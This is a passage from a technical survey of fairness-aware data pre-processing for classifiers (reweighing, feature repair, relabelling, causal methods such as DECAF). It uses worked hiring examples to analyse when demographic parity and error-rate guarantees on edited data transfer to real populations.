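Within group c, a classifier accepts people whose attributes fall in some set of values. Its acceptance rate is the probability of that set, so by definition it differs by at most TV(c) between M and M*. The risk difference subtracts one group's acceptance rate from the other's, and in the worst case the two discrepancies add up:

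|RD(M_h) − RD(M*_h)| ≤ TV(c+) + TV(c-)

The bound holds for every classifier, including one that decides partly at random, because such a classifier's acceptance rate is an average over several sets.

In both examples, the discrepancy equals the bound. The men's raw and repaired scores overlap between 50 and 95, which covers 90% of each distribution, so TV(c+) is 0.1. The women's overlap between 45 and 90, which adds another 0.1. The sum is 0.2, the actual discrepancy. In the reweighing example, the share of people with Z = 1 is 0.50 in each group after editing, but in the population it is 0.56 in one group and 0.44 in the other. Each group contributes 0.06, for a total of 0.12.

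A rule reaches the bound only if it separates the values that became more common from those that became less common, in opposite directions for the two groups. The cut-off of 70 does this. With the SAT scores, the cut-off of 475 produces a discrepancy of 0.71, below the bound of 0.82.

If D* behaves like an independent sample from M*, the bound combines with Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ(t),

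|RD(M_h)| ≤ |RD(D*) + EB(h, D*)| + t + TV(c+) + TV(c-)

More data reduces the margin t. It does not reduce the last two terms, because they come from the editing.

For reweighing, these two terms add up to at most the original risk difference. The weights depend only on group and label, so TV(c) equals the change in the group's share of positive labels times the total variation distance between the attributes of its positive and negative records. That distance is at most 1, and the changes for the two groups add up to the original risk difference, so reweighing can't hide a larger gap than the one it removed from the labels.

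Preferential sampling also stays within this limit in Kamiran and Calders' example of 40 people. Replacing two of the 20 records in each group changes the distribution of that group's attributes by at most 0.1, and the original risk difference was 0.2.

Feature repair has no such limit, because it compares the groups' attributes and does not use the labels. A company that had hired men and women at equal rates could still repair the SAT scores in its training data, train a classifier on them and get a 71-percentage-point gap between men and women when the classifier receives raw scores.

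### Comparison with published bounds

Research on distribution shift addresses the similar question of how unfair a classifier that is fair in one population can be in another. Here M* is the first population and M is the second.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, bound the gap in the second population by the gap in the first plus the change in each group's average prediction. This is the step just before the total variation bound, and it is tighter because it concerns one classifier instead of the worst possible one. Their method is meant for a future population with no available data, so they cannot measure these changes. Instead, they train the model so that each group's average prediction stays stable under small changes to the model's parameters. In one test, on an artificially shifted version of the Adult data, this reduced the risk difference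 from 15.1 to 0.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training, while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.8%. An employer who edits training data can estimate the changes in average prediction, because the unedited records in D are a sample from the population that matters.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) prove two relevant bounds in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. One covers label shift, in which the share of positive labels in each group changes but the distribution of attributes among people with a given label and group stays the same. Reweighing produces this kind of shift. For two groups, the bound is the sum of two products, one per group. Each product is the change in the group's share of positive labels times the difference between the classifier's acceptance rates for the group's positive and negative records. In the reweighing example, each product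 is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the bound is 0.12.

Chen and colleagues point out that a more accurate classifier has a larger difference between these acceptance rates, so its fairness is more sensitive to label shift. They also note that the bound is loose when both groups' acceptance rates move in the same direction. Reweighing moves the label shares in opposite directions, where the bound works best. The bound does not cover preferential sampling, which chooses people partly by their attributes.

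Their other bound uses the ratio of how common a value of Z is in the second population to how common it is in the first. For each group, it multiplies the standard deviation of this ratio by √(a(1 − a)), where a is the acceptance rate in the first population. In the reweighing example, this again gives 0.12. In the test-score example, the ratio is undefined for men with raw scores above 95, since no repaired score is that high. With the SAT scores, the ratio is defined but very large for women with very high scores, and the bound comes to about 6.5, which is useless because a risk difference cannot exceed 1.

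*FairSHAP* (2025) also uses total variation distance, but between the attributes of the two groups rather than between original and edited data. A classifier that does not use C applies the same rule to both groups, so their acceptance rates can differ by no more than the distance between their raw attribute distributions. This bound requires no edited data. After a full feature repair, both groups have the same repaired distribution, so by the triangle inequality the bound is never larger than the sum of TV(c+) and TV(c-).

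| | Test scores | Reweighing | SAT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk difference in M | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Change in each group's average prediction (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Total variation, original to edited | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Total variation between the groups (*FairSHAP*) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Label shift (Chen and colleagues) | does not apply | 0.12 | does not apply |
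| Ratio of frequencies (Chen and colleagues) | undefined | 0.12 | 6.5 |

Each example has only one attribute, but with many attributes, most combinations occur only a few times in the data, which makes total variation distance hard to estimate. The change in a group's average prediction is easy to estimate, because the employer can run the classifier on both versions of the data and compare the group's averages.

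### Repairing every new applicant

One way to restore the guarantee is to repair new cases too. If every applicant's attributes go through the same repair before they reach the classifier, the classifier's inputs follow M*, and the result on D* applies to its decisions.

This changes the system that makes the decisions. In the test-score example, the software must subtract 5 points from each man's score and add 5 to each woman's, which is the same as using a cut-off of 75 for men and 65 for women. It then rejects a man with 72 points and accepts a woman with 67. The system as a whole therefore uses sex, even though the classifier doesn't.

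Feldman and colleagues define their classifier as a function of the repaired attributes, so their guarantee assumes that the classifier receives repaired data. They remove the protected attribute from the classifier's inputs but note that the repair process still has access to it. They give no separate procedure for people who apply after the repair. To repair a new applicant's score, an employer would have to find the applicant's rank among the training records of the same group and look up the repaired score for that rank.

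*Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021) states that repair achieves parity whatever model one uses, but this applies only to models acting on the repaired data.

The repair can sometimes use an attribute correlated with C instead of C itself. Feldman and colleagues mention the Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school to the University of Texas. The rule ranks students within their school, which correlates with race. This makes the distribution of scores alike across schools, but it may still differ between racial groups.

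Using C at decision time may also create a legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US case that Feldman and colleagues discuss, an employer discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because they would have disadvantaged minority candidates. The court found that this discriminated against the majority. Feldman and colleagues write that any repair needs to address this circularity.

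*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gives a procedure for new data. The method changes Z and L at random, with probabilities chosen by an optimisation that keeps the edited data as close as possible to the original while limiting discrimination and the expected change to any one record. For training records, these probabilities depend on C, Z and L. New applicants have no label, so the method averages over the possible labels, weighted by their probability given C and Z. The resulting random transformation needs only C and Z, and the employer applies it to every applicant before the classifier makes a prediction.

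In a 2017 application to US records of reoffending, the transformation changes the age category of some men under 25 to 25–45, and it does so more often for African-American men than for white men with the same record of reoffending. If a court used the system, the software would assess some young defendants as if they were older, depending on a random draw and on their race.

Even with transformed inputs, the guarantee depends on the classifier. Calmon and colleagues assume that, given C and the transformed Z, its predictions have roughly the same distribution as the transformed labels. A classifier that always outputs the more likely label can violate this assumption, as the certificate example showed. Repairing new cases fixes the mismatch between M and M* but does not remove the error bias.

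If the classifier is not allowed to use C, Calmon and colleagues need another condition: among people with the same transformed Z, the transformed label must be independent of C. This makes the optimisation harder, and an algorithm may return a suboptimal solution. One of their workarounds transforms only Z and keeps the original relationship between Z and L, so the employer can train on the original records and transform the inputs at decision time. However, it may be impossible to meet all the limits this way, and the transformation still uses C.

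*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, describes the guarantee for the AIF360 version of this method more narrowly, as "on the dataset, not the model outcome".

*Repairing without Retraining* (2019) randomly transforms the inputs to a finished classifier, without changing the classifier or its training data. In a test on the Adult data, this changed the risk difference from 0.178 to −0.007. It also lowered the chance that the classifier ranked a randomly chosen woman with a positive label above one with a negative label, from 0.895 to 0.758. The method needs C. The paper also notes that randomisation may be impractical for loans because a rejected applicant could apply again.

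### Predicting only from attributes that the editing left alone

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) describes the mismatch as one between the real world and a "fair world." It defines discrimination as the effect of C on L along causal paths judged unacceptable, such as a direct effect of sex on hiring. The fair world, which plays the role of M*, is the distribution closest to the real one in which this effect is zero or within set limits. New applicants come from the real world, so a result about the fair world does not automatically hold for them.

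The method solves this by predicting only from attributes whose distribution is the same in both worlds. Nobody knows what values an applicant's other attributes would have had in the fair world, so the method averages over all possible values, weighting each by its probability in the fair world given the shared attributes.

Suppose sex and job type are related differently in the employer's fair world, but the distribution of sex and degree is the same. The software then uses an applicant's sex and degree but not the job type on the application. It calculates the chance of being hired for each job type and averages these chances, weighting them by the fair-world probabilities of the job types.

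Nabi and Shpitser accept that this ignores known information and consider it unavoidable, since using all the information as effectively as possible leads to discrimination. The prediction can even lose all ability to distinguish between applicants. In the reweighing example, Z has a different distribution in M and M*, and only C is shared. Averaging over Z gives every applicant a 50% chance of a positive label.

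How much information the method discards depends on which parts of the model the employer adjusts to remove the effect. If the employer adjusts only the model of the label, all the attributes remain usable. Nabi and Shpitser discuss several ways to estimate the direct effect, which require adjusting different parts. One of them requires the software to ignore the protected attribute and everything it influences.

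They also criticise Zhang, Wu and Wu's causal relabelling method for repairing the data without modifying new cases, and conclude that it offers no guarantee for those cases. This criticism is too broad, because the method replaces only the probability table for the label. The applicants' attributes therefore have the same distribution in the repaired data as in the original population, apart from errors in estimating the causal graph and its tables. The classifier's errors can still cause discrimination, but transforming the applicants' attributes would not prevent that.

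Nabi and Shpitser later came to consider the averaging inefficient. Their 2019 paper with Malinsky, *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, proposes training on old and new cases together. The employer knows the new applicants' attributes but not their outcomes, so the method treats those outcomes as missing data. It fits one model to the combined records, subject to the fairness constraint, and uses that model to fill in the missing outcomes. The most accurate version also weights each record, choosing the weights together with the rest of the model. The software can then use all of an applicant's attributes.

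In their simulation of 5,000 records, a fifth of them without outcomes, the mean squared prediction error was 3.50 with the averaging method, 1.17 with the new one, and 1.00 with an unconstrained model. The drawback is that the employer has to retrain the model whenever someone applies, and one person's prediction can depend on who else is applying.

It is less clear that the new method makes predictions about real applicants fair. In the simulation, Nabi and colleagues found a direct effect of C of 0.02, compared with 2.19 in the unconstrained model, but they measured the 0.02 in the fair world. The method has the same mismatch as reweighing, because its constraint applies to a weighted average over the records, while in reality each applicant counts once. Suppose there are two equally common types of applicant, and being in c+ raises the chance of a positive prediction by 10 percentage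 points for the first type and lowers it by 5 for the second. If the method gives the second type twice the weight of the first, the weighted average effect is zero, but the actual average is 2.5 percentage points in favour of c+.

### Whether it is necessary to change only the labels

In Corollary 1, Zhang and colleagues present their condition on relabelled data as sufficient for a guarantee. They write in the conclusion that one "should only modify the labels" to obtain a guarantee, which sounds like a necessary condition, but their proof shows only that the condition in Corollary 1 is sufficient.

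The risk difference is the same in M and M* for every classifier that uses C and Z if and only if the editing leaves the distribution of Z within each group unchanged. If the distribution is unchanged, both distances in the total variation bound are zero, so the risk difference can't change. If it does change, some classifier will have a different risk difference in M and M*. For example, if some set of attribute values became more common among women, a rule that accepts only women with those values would have a different risk difference.

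Relabelling meets this condition, and so do some other changes. For instance, an employer could triple the weight of every woman's record. Women would then have more influence on training, but the distribution of attributes within each sex would stay the same.

For one particular classifier, a weaker condition is enough: the editing must change both groups' acceptance rates by the same amount. If the employer added 5 points to everyone's test score, the cut-off of 70 would accept 70% of men instead of 60%, and 50% of women instead of 40%. The risk difference would still be 0.2.

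*Capuchin* (2019) gives a condition for a different fairness measure. It divides attributes into admissible ones, which may influence the decision, and inadmissible ones. The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) says the method inserts and removes records until the protected attribute no longer influences the outcome through inadmissible attributes. Suppose people with the same admissible attributes have the same chance of a positive label in the repaired data, whatever their group and inadmissible attributes. *Capuchin* proves that this property carries over to new cases if the repair preserves how group and inadmissible attributes are distributed among people with the same admissible attributes. The repair is still allowed to change how common the admissible attributes are. Two of the paper's repair methods meet the condition only approximately, which weakens the guarantee.

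An employer who trains on repaired or reweighed records can also obtain a guarantee without using M*, by computing the risk difference from the finished classifier's positive predictions on the original records. As with relabelling, the uniform bound applies however the algorithm chose the classifier, so with probability at least 1 − δ(t) the population risk difference is within t of this value.

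If the deployed system also repairs new applicants' attributes, the count must include that step, and H must contain the combined rules. As before, testing on records that were not used in training or repair gives a much smaller margin. In the test-score example, the count on the original records would be about 0.2, so the employer would know before deployment that the repair had not worked.

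## Conditions on the data alone: when the best classifier will be fair

An employer who trains its own software can check its predictions on the original records, test it on new applicants and change some decisions if a gap between groups remains. Someone who publishes edited data for others, such as an industry association that collects applicant files from many companies, can do none of this because they will never see the classifiers trained on the data. Many of the companies that use the data will care only about accuracy, so the publisher needs a property of the data that makes the most accurate classifier fair.

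### A definition with two distributions

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) is a paper on generating fair artificial records from a causal model. It defines the modified model M* as fair with respect to the original population M if the optimal classifier for M* meets the chosen fairness criterion when it makes predictions on M. For demographic parity, the most accurate classifier on M* must have a risk difference of zero in its predictions on M.

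If both were M*, the definition would be too easy to satisfy. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, give an example with four yes-or-no variables, which fits the employer's model if sex has no direct effect on hiring:

```
Sex ----> Job type ----> Hired <---- Degree
```

Suppose that half of the applicants are men, that 80% of men and 40% of women apply for management jobs, and that half of the applicants have a degree, whatever their sex and job type. The company hires at these rates:

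| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Management job | 85% | 65% |
| Other job | 35% | 15% |

The company thus hires 65% of men and 45% of women. The most accurate classifier accepts everyone who applies for a management job and rejects everyone else. It agrees with 75% of the company's decisions and has a risk difference of 0.4.

Now the association replaces everyone's recorded sex with the result of a coin flip, so recorded sex is unrelated to job type, hiring and everything else in the edited file. The recorded men and women have the same hiring rate, and a classifier trained on the file has a risk difference of zero when a company tests it on other records from that file. But the classifier still follows the rule "accept management applicants", because the coin flips did not change how job type relates to hiring. Among real applicants, it accepts 80% of men and 40% of women.

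*Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) reports that classifiers trained on generated data with a small parity gap can likewise be unfair on real data.

Deleting the sex column would give the same classifier as randomising it. The supplementary material for *DECAF* (2021) describes a further problem with deletion. If race influences both where people live and whether they get a loan, hiding race makes the postcode more informative about the loan. The postcode then also reflects some of the direct discrimination.

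### Which attributes the best classifier uses

The condition for parity in *DECAF* relies on two ideas from the theory of causal graphs, the Markov boundary and d-separation.

The Markov boundary of L is the smallest set of variables such that, once we know their values, no other variable improves the prediction of L. In a causal graph it normally consists of L's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the example, hiring has no effects, so its boundary is job type and degree. Sex is outside the boundary because it affects hiring only through job type.

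D-separation is a way to identify independent variables from a graph. A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. With nothing held fixed, a path is blocked if two arrows on it point to the same variable. Two variables are d-separated, and therefore independent, if every path between them is blocked. The only path from sex to degree runs through job type and hiring, and it is blocked because the arrows from job type and degree both point to hiring. Sex and degree are therefore d-separated, while sex and job type are not.

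Holding variables fixed changes which paths are open. Comparing only people with the same job type blocks the path from sex through job type to hiring. Looking only at people who were hired opens the path between sex and degree, because the arrows on that path meet at hiring. Among those hired, 58% of men and 61% of women have a degree, even though the rates are equal among all applicants. An association that published only the files of successful applicants would create this dependence in the published data.

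### The condition for parity

Let G be the causal graph of M and G* the causal graph of M*. Proposition 1 in *DECAF*, applied to demographic parity, is:

*If every variable in the Markov boundary of L in G* is d-separated from C in G, then the optimal classifier for M* satisfies demographic parity on M.*

The proof has three steps:

1. The optimal classifier bases its prediction on the probability of a positive label given C and Z in M*. By the definition of the Markov boundary, this probability depends only on the boundary variables. Call their values b. The classifier is therefore a function of b.
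2. In G, no open path leads from C to any of the boundary variables. In the original population, b therefore has the same distribution in c+ and c-.
3. A function of b then also has the same distribution in both groups, so the acceptance rates are equal.

The modified graph G* determines which attributes the classifier uses, and the original graph G determines how those attributes are distributed among real people. The file with randomised sex fails the condition because job type is in the boundary in G* and depends on sex in G. This dependence is absent from G* because the coin flips removed the arrow from sex to job type.

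The argument also holds for cut-offs other than 50%. A company that considers a bad hire worse than a missed good one may accept only applicants with a probability above 80%, and its rule is still a function of b.

The full proposition allows for attributes R that legitimately explain a difference between groups. If each boundary variable is d-separated from C given R, the predictions are independent of C among people with the same R. An association that regards job type as a legitimate explanation could publish the original hiring records unchanged, because the best classifier treats men and women alike when they apply for the same type of job.

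*Capuchin* (2019) used the Markov boundary of a classifier's output. If the graph shows every independence, a classifier meets that paper's fairness measure exactly when its output is independent of the protected attribute given the admissible attributes in that boundary. A publisher cannot check this condition without knowing the classifier.

### Removing arrows from the graph

The proposition leads to an editing method. For parity, the publisher removes the arrow between L and each variable in L's boundary that is not d-separated from C in the original graph. In the example, that is the arrow from job type to hiring. If the company also treated men and women differently when their files were the same, the publisher would have to remove the arrow from sex to hiring too.

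If the files include starting salaries, the publisher must also cut the arrow from hiring to salary. In the original population, salary depends on hiring, and hiring depends on sex.

Parity requires removing the most arrows. If the best classifier only has to avoid using C directly, the publisher removes the arrow between C and L. If C and L share an effect, the publisher also removes one of the two arrows into that effect, since a shared effect would put C back into the boundary of L. This guarantee holds for any population, because the classifier does not use C whatever data it is applied to. For fairness given explanatory attributes R, the publisher removes only the arrows to boundary variables that still depend on C when R is held fixed.

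After removing an arrow, the publisher has to generate new labels, and the equation for L needs some value in place of the removed cause. The supplementary material for *DECAF* compares two choices: a random draw from the variable's overall distribution, or one fixed value for everyone. In the example, 60% of all applicants want management jobs. With random draws, the rate of positive labels becomes

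with a degree: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.65
without a degree: 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.45

and the best classifier accepts everyone with a degree. It accepts half of the men and half of the women, and it agrees with 60% of the company's original decisions, compared with 75% before. If the association instead treats everyone as a management applicant, the rates are 85% and 65%, and the best classifier accepts everyone. This satisfies parity too, but it is useless for choosing between applicants.

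A fixed value can be better than a random draw when the publisher knows how the discrimination worked. Suppose a lender refused loans to some people because they belonged to c-. If a random draw replaces each person's group in the equation, some people from both groups count as members of c- and are refused loans for no good reason. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore suggest treating everyone as a member of c+ in such cases.

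### Why this condition prevents error bias

An association could also remove the gap in the labels without removing any arrows. For instance, it could lower men's hiring rate by 10 percentage points and raise women's by 10 for every combination of job type and degree. Both groups would then have 55% positive labels. But for both sexes, the rates would remain above 50% for management applicants and below 50% for other applicants, so the best classifier wouldn't change.

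| Published file | Risk difference in its labels | Best classifier accepts | Risk difference of predictions on the file | Risk difference of predictions in the original population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.2 | Management applicants | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sex randomised | 0 | Management applicants | 0 | 0.4 |
| Labels shifted by sex | 0 | Management applicants | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Arrow from job type removed | 0 | People with a degree | 0 | 0 |

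In the file with shifted labels, the risk difference of 0.4 is error bias from rounding, as in the certificate example. Both sex and job type are now in the boundary of L, and their effects on the labels cancel only on average.

With the arrow removed, the classifier uses only the degree, which is equally common among men and women. Any rounding therefore affects both groups in the same way, and nothing has to cancel out. On the edited labels, 17.5% of each group are false positives and 22.5% are false negatives, so the error bias is zero even though the classifier is wrong about 40% of each group.

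### Whether the condition is also necessary

Van Breugel and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 of *DECAF* that the condition is also necessary if M and M* are both faithful, meaning that every independence in each distribution appears as a d-separation in its graph. Faithfulness rules out effects that happen to cancel, like those in the shifted labels. They argue that if some boundary variable depends on C in M, the prediction depends on that variable and therefore on C.

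For yes-or-no predictions, this condition is too strong. Suppose the edited hiring rates were 90% for management applicants and 70% for everyone else. Job type would be in the boundary and would depend on sex, but the best classifier would accept everyone because both rates are above 50%.

The last step of the argument can fail even if the classifier outputs probabilities. Suppose there are three job types, and half of the men and half of the women choose the first. The second is chosen by 30% of men and 20% of women, and the third by 20% of men and 30% of women. The association randomises sex and edits the labels so that the hiring rate is 70% for the first job type and 40% for the other two. The optimal prediction is then 70% for half of each group and 40% for the other half, so parity holds although job type depends on sex. Both distributions can still be faithful, because faithfulness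 concerns only the variables in the graph, and the prediction is not one of them. If a publisher can't meet the condition, a gap is therefore likely but not certain.

### What the publisher has to rely on

Proposition 1 is about the optimal classifier. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that users have a learning method that can approximate any function and that the published file is large enough.

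Proxies can reappear by chance in a small file. Suppose the file with the arrow removed has only 20 records for each combination of sex, job type and degree, and a company's software predicts the majority label for each combination. Among people without a degree, 45% have positive labels, so a group of 20 such people has a positive majority about a quarter of the time. The software could then accept men without degrees who want management jobs and reject women without degrees who want the same jobs.

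A method that is too simple can also make unfair predictions. If the edited labels favour applicants with a medium amount of experience, a method that fits only straight lines can't represent this. It may instead use another attribute that is correlated with medium experience, and that attribute may depend on sex.

More than one classifier can be optimal. If the published file contains no women who applied for management jobs, every rule for such women is equally accurate on the file, including one that rejects them all. When positive and negative labels are equally likely, both predictions are optimal, and a classifier can break the tie by sex.

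The association can avoid all these problems by publishing only the attributes that are jointly independent of C in the original population. In the example, it would release the degree column with the original labels. Their positive rates given the degree are also 65% and 45%, so the best classifier is the same as before. But now every classifier, even a badly trained one, satisfies parity in M because the degree is the only attribute it can use. Removing arrows instead keeps the other columns available for other purposes, but this also makes misuse possible.

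Both approaches require correct knowledge of what is independent of C. The directions of the arrows don't matter for parity as long as the graph has the right d-separations. Leaving out a hidden common cause can make those d-separations wrong. For example, if family background influences both religion and education but is missing from the graph, the two may appear d-separated when they are dependent. A small dependence does little harm, though. If 55% of men and 50% of women have degrees, the degree rule has a risk difference of 0.05.

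Testing each column against C separately isn't enough. Suppose applicants state whether they prefer day or evening shifts and the north or south office. On each question, half the men and half the women give each answer. But the men always choose either days in the north or evenings in the south, while the women always choose either days in the south or evenings in the north. Neither answer alone is related to sex, but the two together reveal it. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that adding an attribute that is harmless on its own to a harmless set of other attributes can allow the worst possible discrimination.

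### Ideal distributions

*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) also puts a condition on the data. It calls a distribution ideal if the optimal classifier, which may use C, has no unfairness on that distribution, whatever weights the user assigns to false positives and false negatives. This definition uses the same distribution, M*, to train and evaluate the classifier. The file with randomised sex is therefore ideal, even though its best classifier has a risk difference of 0.4 among real applicants.

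Their main results are about equal opportunity, which means that people with positive labels have the same chance of a positive prediction in both groups. Suppose Z is a single score that follows a normal distribution among the hired and among the rejected in each group. The distribution is then ideal for equal opportunity if and only if these quantities are the same in both groups:

- the difference between the average scores of rejected and hired people, divided by the standard deviation among the hired
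- the ratio of the standard deviation among the hired to that among the rejected
- the ratio of hired to rejected people.

The same conditions are sufficient for demographic parity, and they can hold even when men and women have different scores. For example, the distribution is ideal if hired men average 70 and rejected men 50, hired women average 60 and rejected women 40, all four groups have the same standard deviation, and half of the men and half of the women are hired. The optimal classifier then uses a cut-off of 60 for men and 50 for women.

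Reweighing achieves only the last condition, so Sharma and colleagues say their method could be used as a second stage after it. For normal distributions, they search for the ideal distribution closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

They also prove that the error rates of a classifier trained on an ideal distribution differ by at most √(2 × KL) between the original and ideal data. They state that its equal opportunity gap on the original data is at most √(8 × KL). This second bound would give the publisher an approximate guarantee for raw inputs, but it is wrong when one group is small.

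To see why, suppose all scores have a standard deviation of 10 and half of each group was hired. Hired men average 70 and rejected men 50. In the original records, hired and rejected women both average 50, so the score does not distinguish them. The publisher moves the averages to 60 for hired women and 40 for rejected women, which makes the distribution ideal. The optimal cut-offs are 60 for men and 50 for women, and on the edited scores the classifier accepts 84% of hired people in both groups. On the original scores, it accepts 84% of the hired men but only 50% of the hired women, a gap of 0.34.

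If women make up 1% of the records, the KL divergence is 0.005 and the bound is 0.20, which is below the actual gap. The divergence weights each group by its share of the records, while equal opportunity weights them equally. If women make up half of the records, the bound is 1.41, which is correct but useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. A safe bound is the sum, over the two groups, of the total variation distance between the distributions of original and edited attributes among people with positive labels, which is 0.38 here.

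The exact result therefore holds only for edited inputs. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues predict people's occupations from a language model's numerical representations of their biographies, and they edit all the representations before classifying them. An employer would likewise have to change the score of every woman who applies, raising some scores and lowering others. But the edit used on the training data depends on whether the company hired the woman, which nobody knows yet for a new applicant.

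### Guarantees for classifiers that are not optimal

*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) considers a data publisher who doesn't know what kind of model each user will train. The publisher trains its own model while learning a transformation of the attributes and, if necessary, the labels. The transformation makes the model's predictions accurate and as independent of C as possible, within limits that keep the edited data close to the original.

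They measure dependence by the maximal correlation, ρ, which is the highest correlation between any function of the predictions and any function of C. It ranges from zero, when the predictions and C are independent, to one. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, it is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. For the rule that accepts management applicants, ρ is 0.41. They convert ρ into a distance, d = √(2 − 2ρ), which they also use to compare predictions with labels.

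The user's model is guaranteed to be no less fair than the same kind of model trained on the original data if the reduction in ρ for the publisher's model is at least the sum of

- the amount by which ρ on the original data is higher for the publisher's kind of model than for the user's
- the distance between the user's predictions and the edited labels
- the distance between the publisher's predictions and the edited labels
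- a term that grows with the size of the edits and with the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model on the original data.

This assumes that the publisher's model is flexible enough to imitate any model the user might train. It also assumes that a small change in an applicant's attributes changes a prediction only by a limited amount, which may not hold for models based on decision trees.

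The condition is hard to meet. In the hiring example, the publisher can reduce ρ by at most 0.41. Suppose both kinds of model are equally unfair on the original data, and half of the edited labels and half of the predictions are positive. Even without the last term, each model's predictions would have to match about 99% of the edited labels. The theorem behind the condition is less demanding because it compares the two models' predictions directly, and these would have to match for about 96% of people. Even when the guarantee applies, the gap can still be large, because the guarantee ensures only that editing has not made it worse, as measured by ρ.

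Sohn and colleagues prove this for transformed inputs. They explicitly assume that users apply the same transformation to new cases, and the transformation takes C as an input. A company that downloads the edited files and runs its classifier on raw applications gets no guarantee unless the publisher set the limit for changing attributes to zero and edited only the labels. In that case, the transformed inputs are the same as the original ones.

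| | Classifiers covered | Inputs for which fairness is proved | What a user must do with new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Breugel and colleagues | Optimal on M* | Original | Nothing |
| Sharma and colleagues | Optimal on M* for any error costs | Edited | Edit their attributes |
| Sohn and colleagues | Any that meets the conditions | Edited | Transform their attributes, using C |

### Why no dataset can make every classifier fair

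Lechner and colleagues ask whether a publisher could protect against every use of the data. They study representations, which are fixed transformations of people's attributes, and assume that the classifier receives transformed inputs both in training and in use. They distinguish between users who want to discriminate, users who care only about accuracy, and users who want to be fair. A guarantee against users who want to discriminate has to cover every classifier that anyone could build on the representation.

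For demographic parity, such a guarantee can't hold for every population. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, there must be someone it accepts in one group and someone it rejects in the other. On a population made up of equal numbers of people like these two, the classifier has a risk difference of 1 or −1. A representation that permits any classifier other than "accept everyone" and "reject everyone" is therefore unsafe for some population.

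This could happen in practice with the rule that accepts people with degrees. The rule satisfies parity for the applicants in the example, but it would have a risk difference of 0.3 for a job at another company where 70% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants have degrees.

A guarantee is possible if the population is fixed and the publisher knows what it is. Lechner and colleagues attribute the positive results in earlier papers to this assumption, but consider it unrealistic for many uses. University applicants, for example, differ between programmes and from year to year. Van Breugel and van der Schaar acknowledge that *DECAF* has the same limitation, because the publisher has to know where others will use the classifier and often doesn't.

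Knowing the population is not enough to guarantee fairness when the fairness measure depends on the true labels. Equalised odds, for example, requires both groups to have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. Suppose one company wants to predict which applicants will pass their probation and another wants to predict who will stay for five years. Lechner and colleagues prove that if men and women differ in how often they do either of these things, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and guarantee that every classifier using it satisfies equalised odds on both.

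The proof treats the correct answers for one task as predictions for the other. If the representation allows perfect predictions, then "passes probation" is one of the possible classifiers, and it must have equal error rates in both groups as a prediction of who stays. The same must hold with the tasks swapped. People fall into four types, according to whether they pass and whether they stay. Given the equal error rates, the four types must occur in the same proportions among men and women, so men and women can't differ on either task. The published theorem omits one exception, two tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting who passes and who fails.

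Sharma and colleagues avoid these impossibility results by limiting their guarantee to optimal classifiers. *DECAF* does the same and specifies the population its guarantee covers. *Fair Representation* (2021) still aims to satisfy several fairness measures for unknown tasks, but guarantees them only approximately. It finds that a representation can be perfectly fair and perfectly separate positive from negative cases only if both groups have the same share of positive labels. Otherwise, the publisher has to trade fairness against separation.

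## Which fairness measures carry over under which change to the data

The guarantee for relabelled data covers demographic parity, which compares how often a classifier accepts men and women. Other fairness measures depend on whether the classifier's decisions match the labels, which relabelling changes.

Equal opportunity compares each group's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of people with positive labels whom the classifier accepts. Equalised odds also compares each group's false-positive rate (FPR), the share of people with negative labels whom the classifier accepts.

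### Error rates after relabelling

Suppose an employer hired 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. It relabels ten of the hired men as rejected and ten of the rejected women as hired, then trains a classifier that reproduces the new labels exactly.

| | People accepted | TPR, new labels | TPR, original labels | FPR, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 1 | 50/60 = 0.833 | 0/40 = 0 |
| Women | 50 | 1 | 40/40 = 1 | 10/60 = 0.167 |

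Demographic parity holds whichever labels we use, because acceptance rates don't involve labels. The gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate are both zero on the new labels and 0.167 on the original ones.

A better classifier could not have avoided this entirely. If π is a group's share of positive labels, its acceptance rate is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

If men and women had the same TPR and FPR on the original labels, their acceptance rates would differ by (0.6 − 0.4) × (TPR − FPR). Parity and equalised odds can therefore both hold only if the classifier accepts people with positive and negative labels at the same rate, which makes it useless for predicting the label. Parity and equal opportunity can both hold without this restriction. For example, a classifier could accept 48 hired and 2 rejected men, and 32 hired and 18 rejected women. It would accept 50 people from each group,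 with a TPR of 0.8 in both.

Massaging changes labels in only one direction within each group, so a group's TPR changes by at most the number of its changed labels divided by the larger of its positive-label counts before and after the edit. In the example, this limit is 10/60 = 0.167 for men, whose TPR changes by the full amount, and 10/50 = 0.2 for women.

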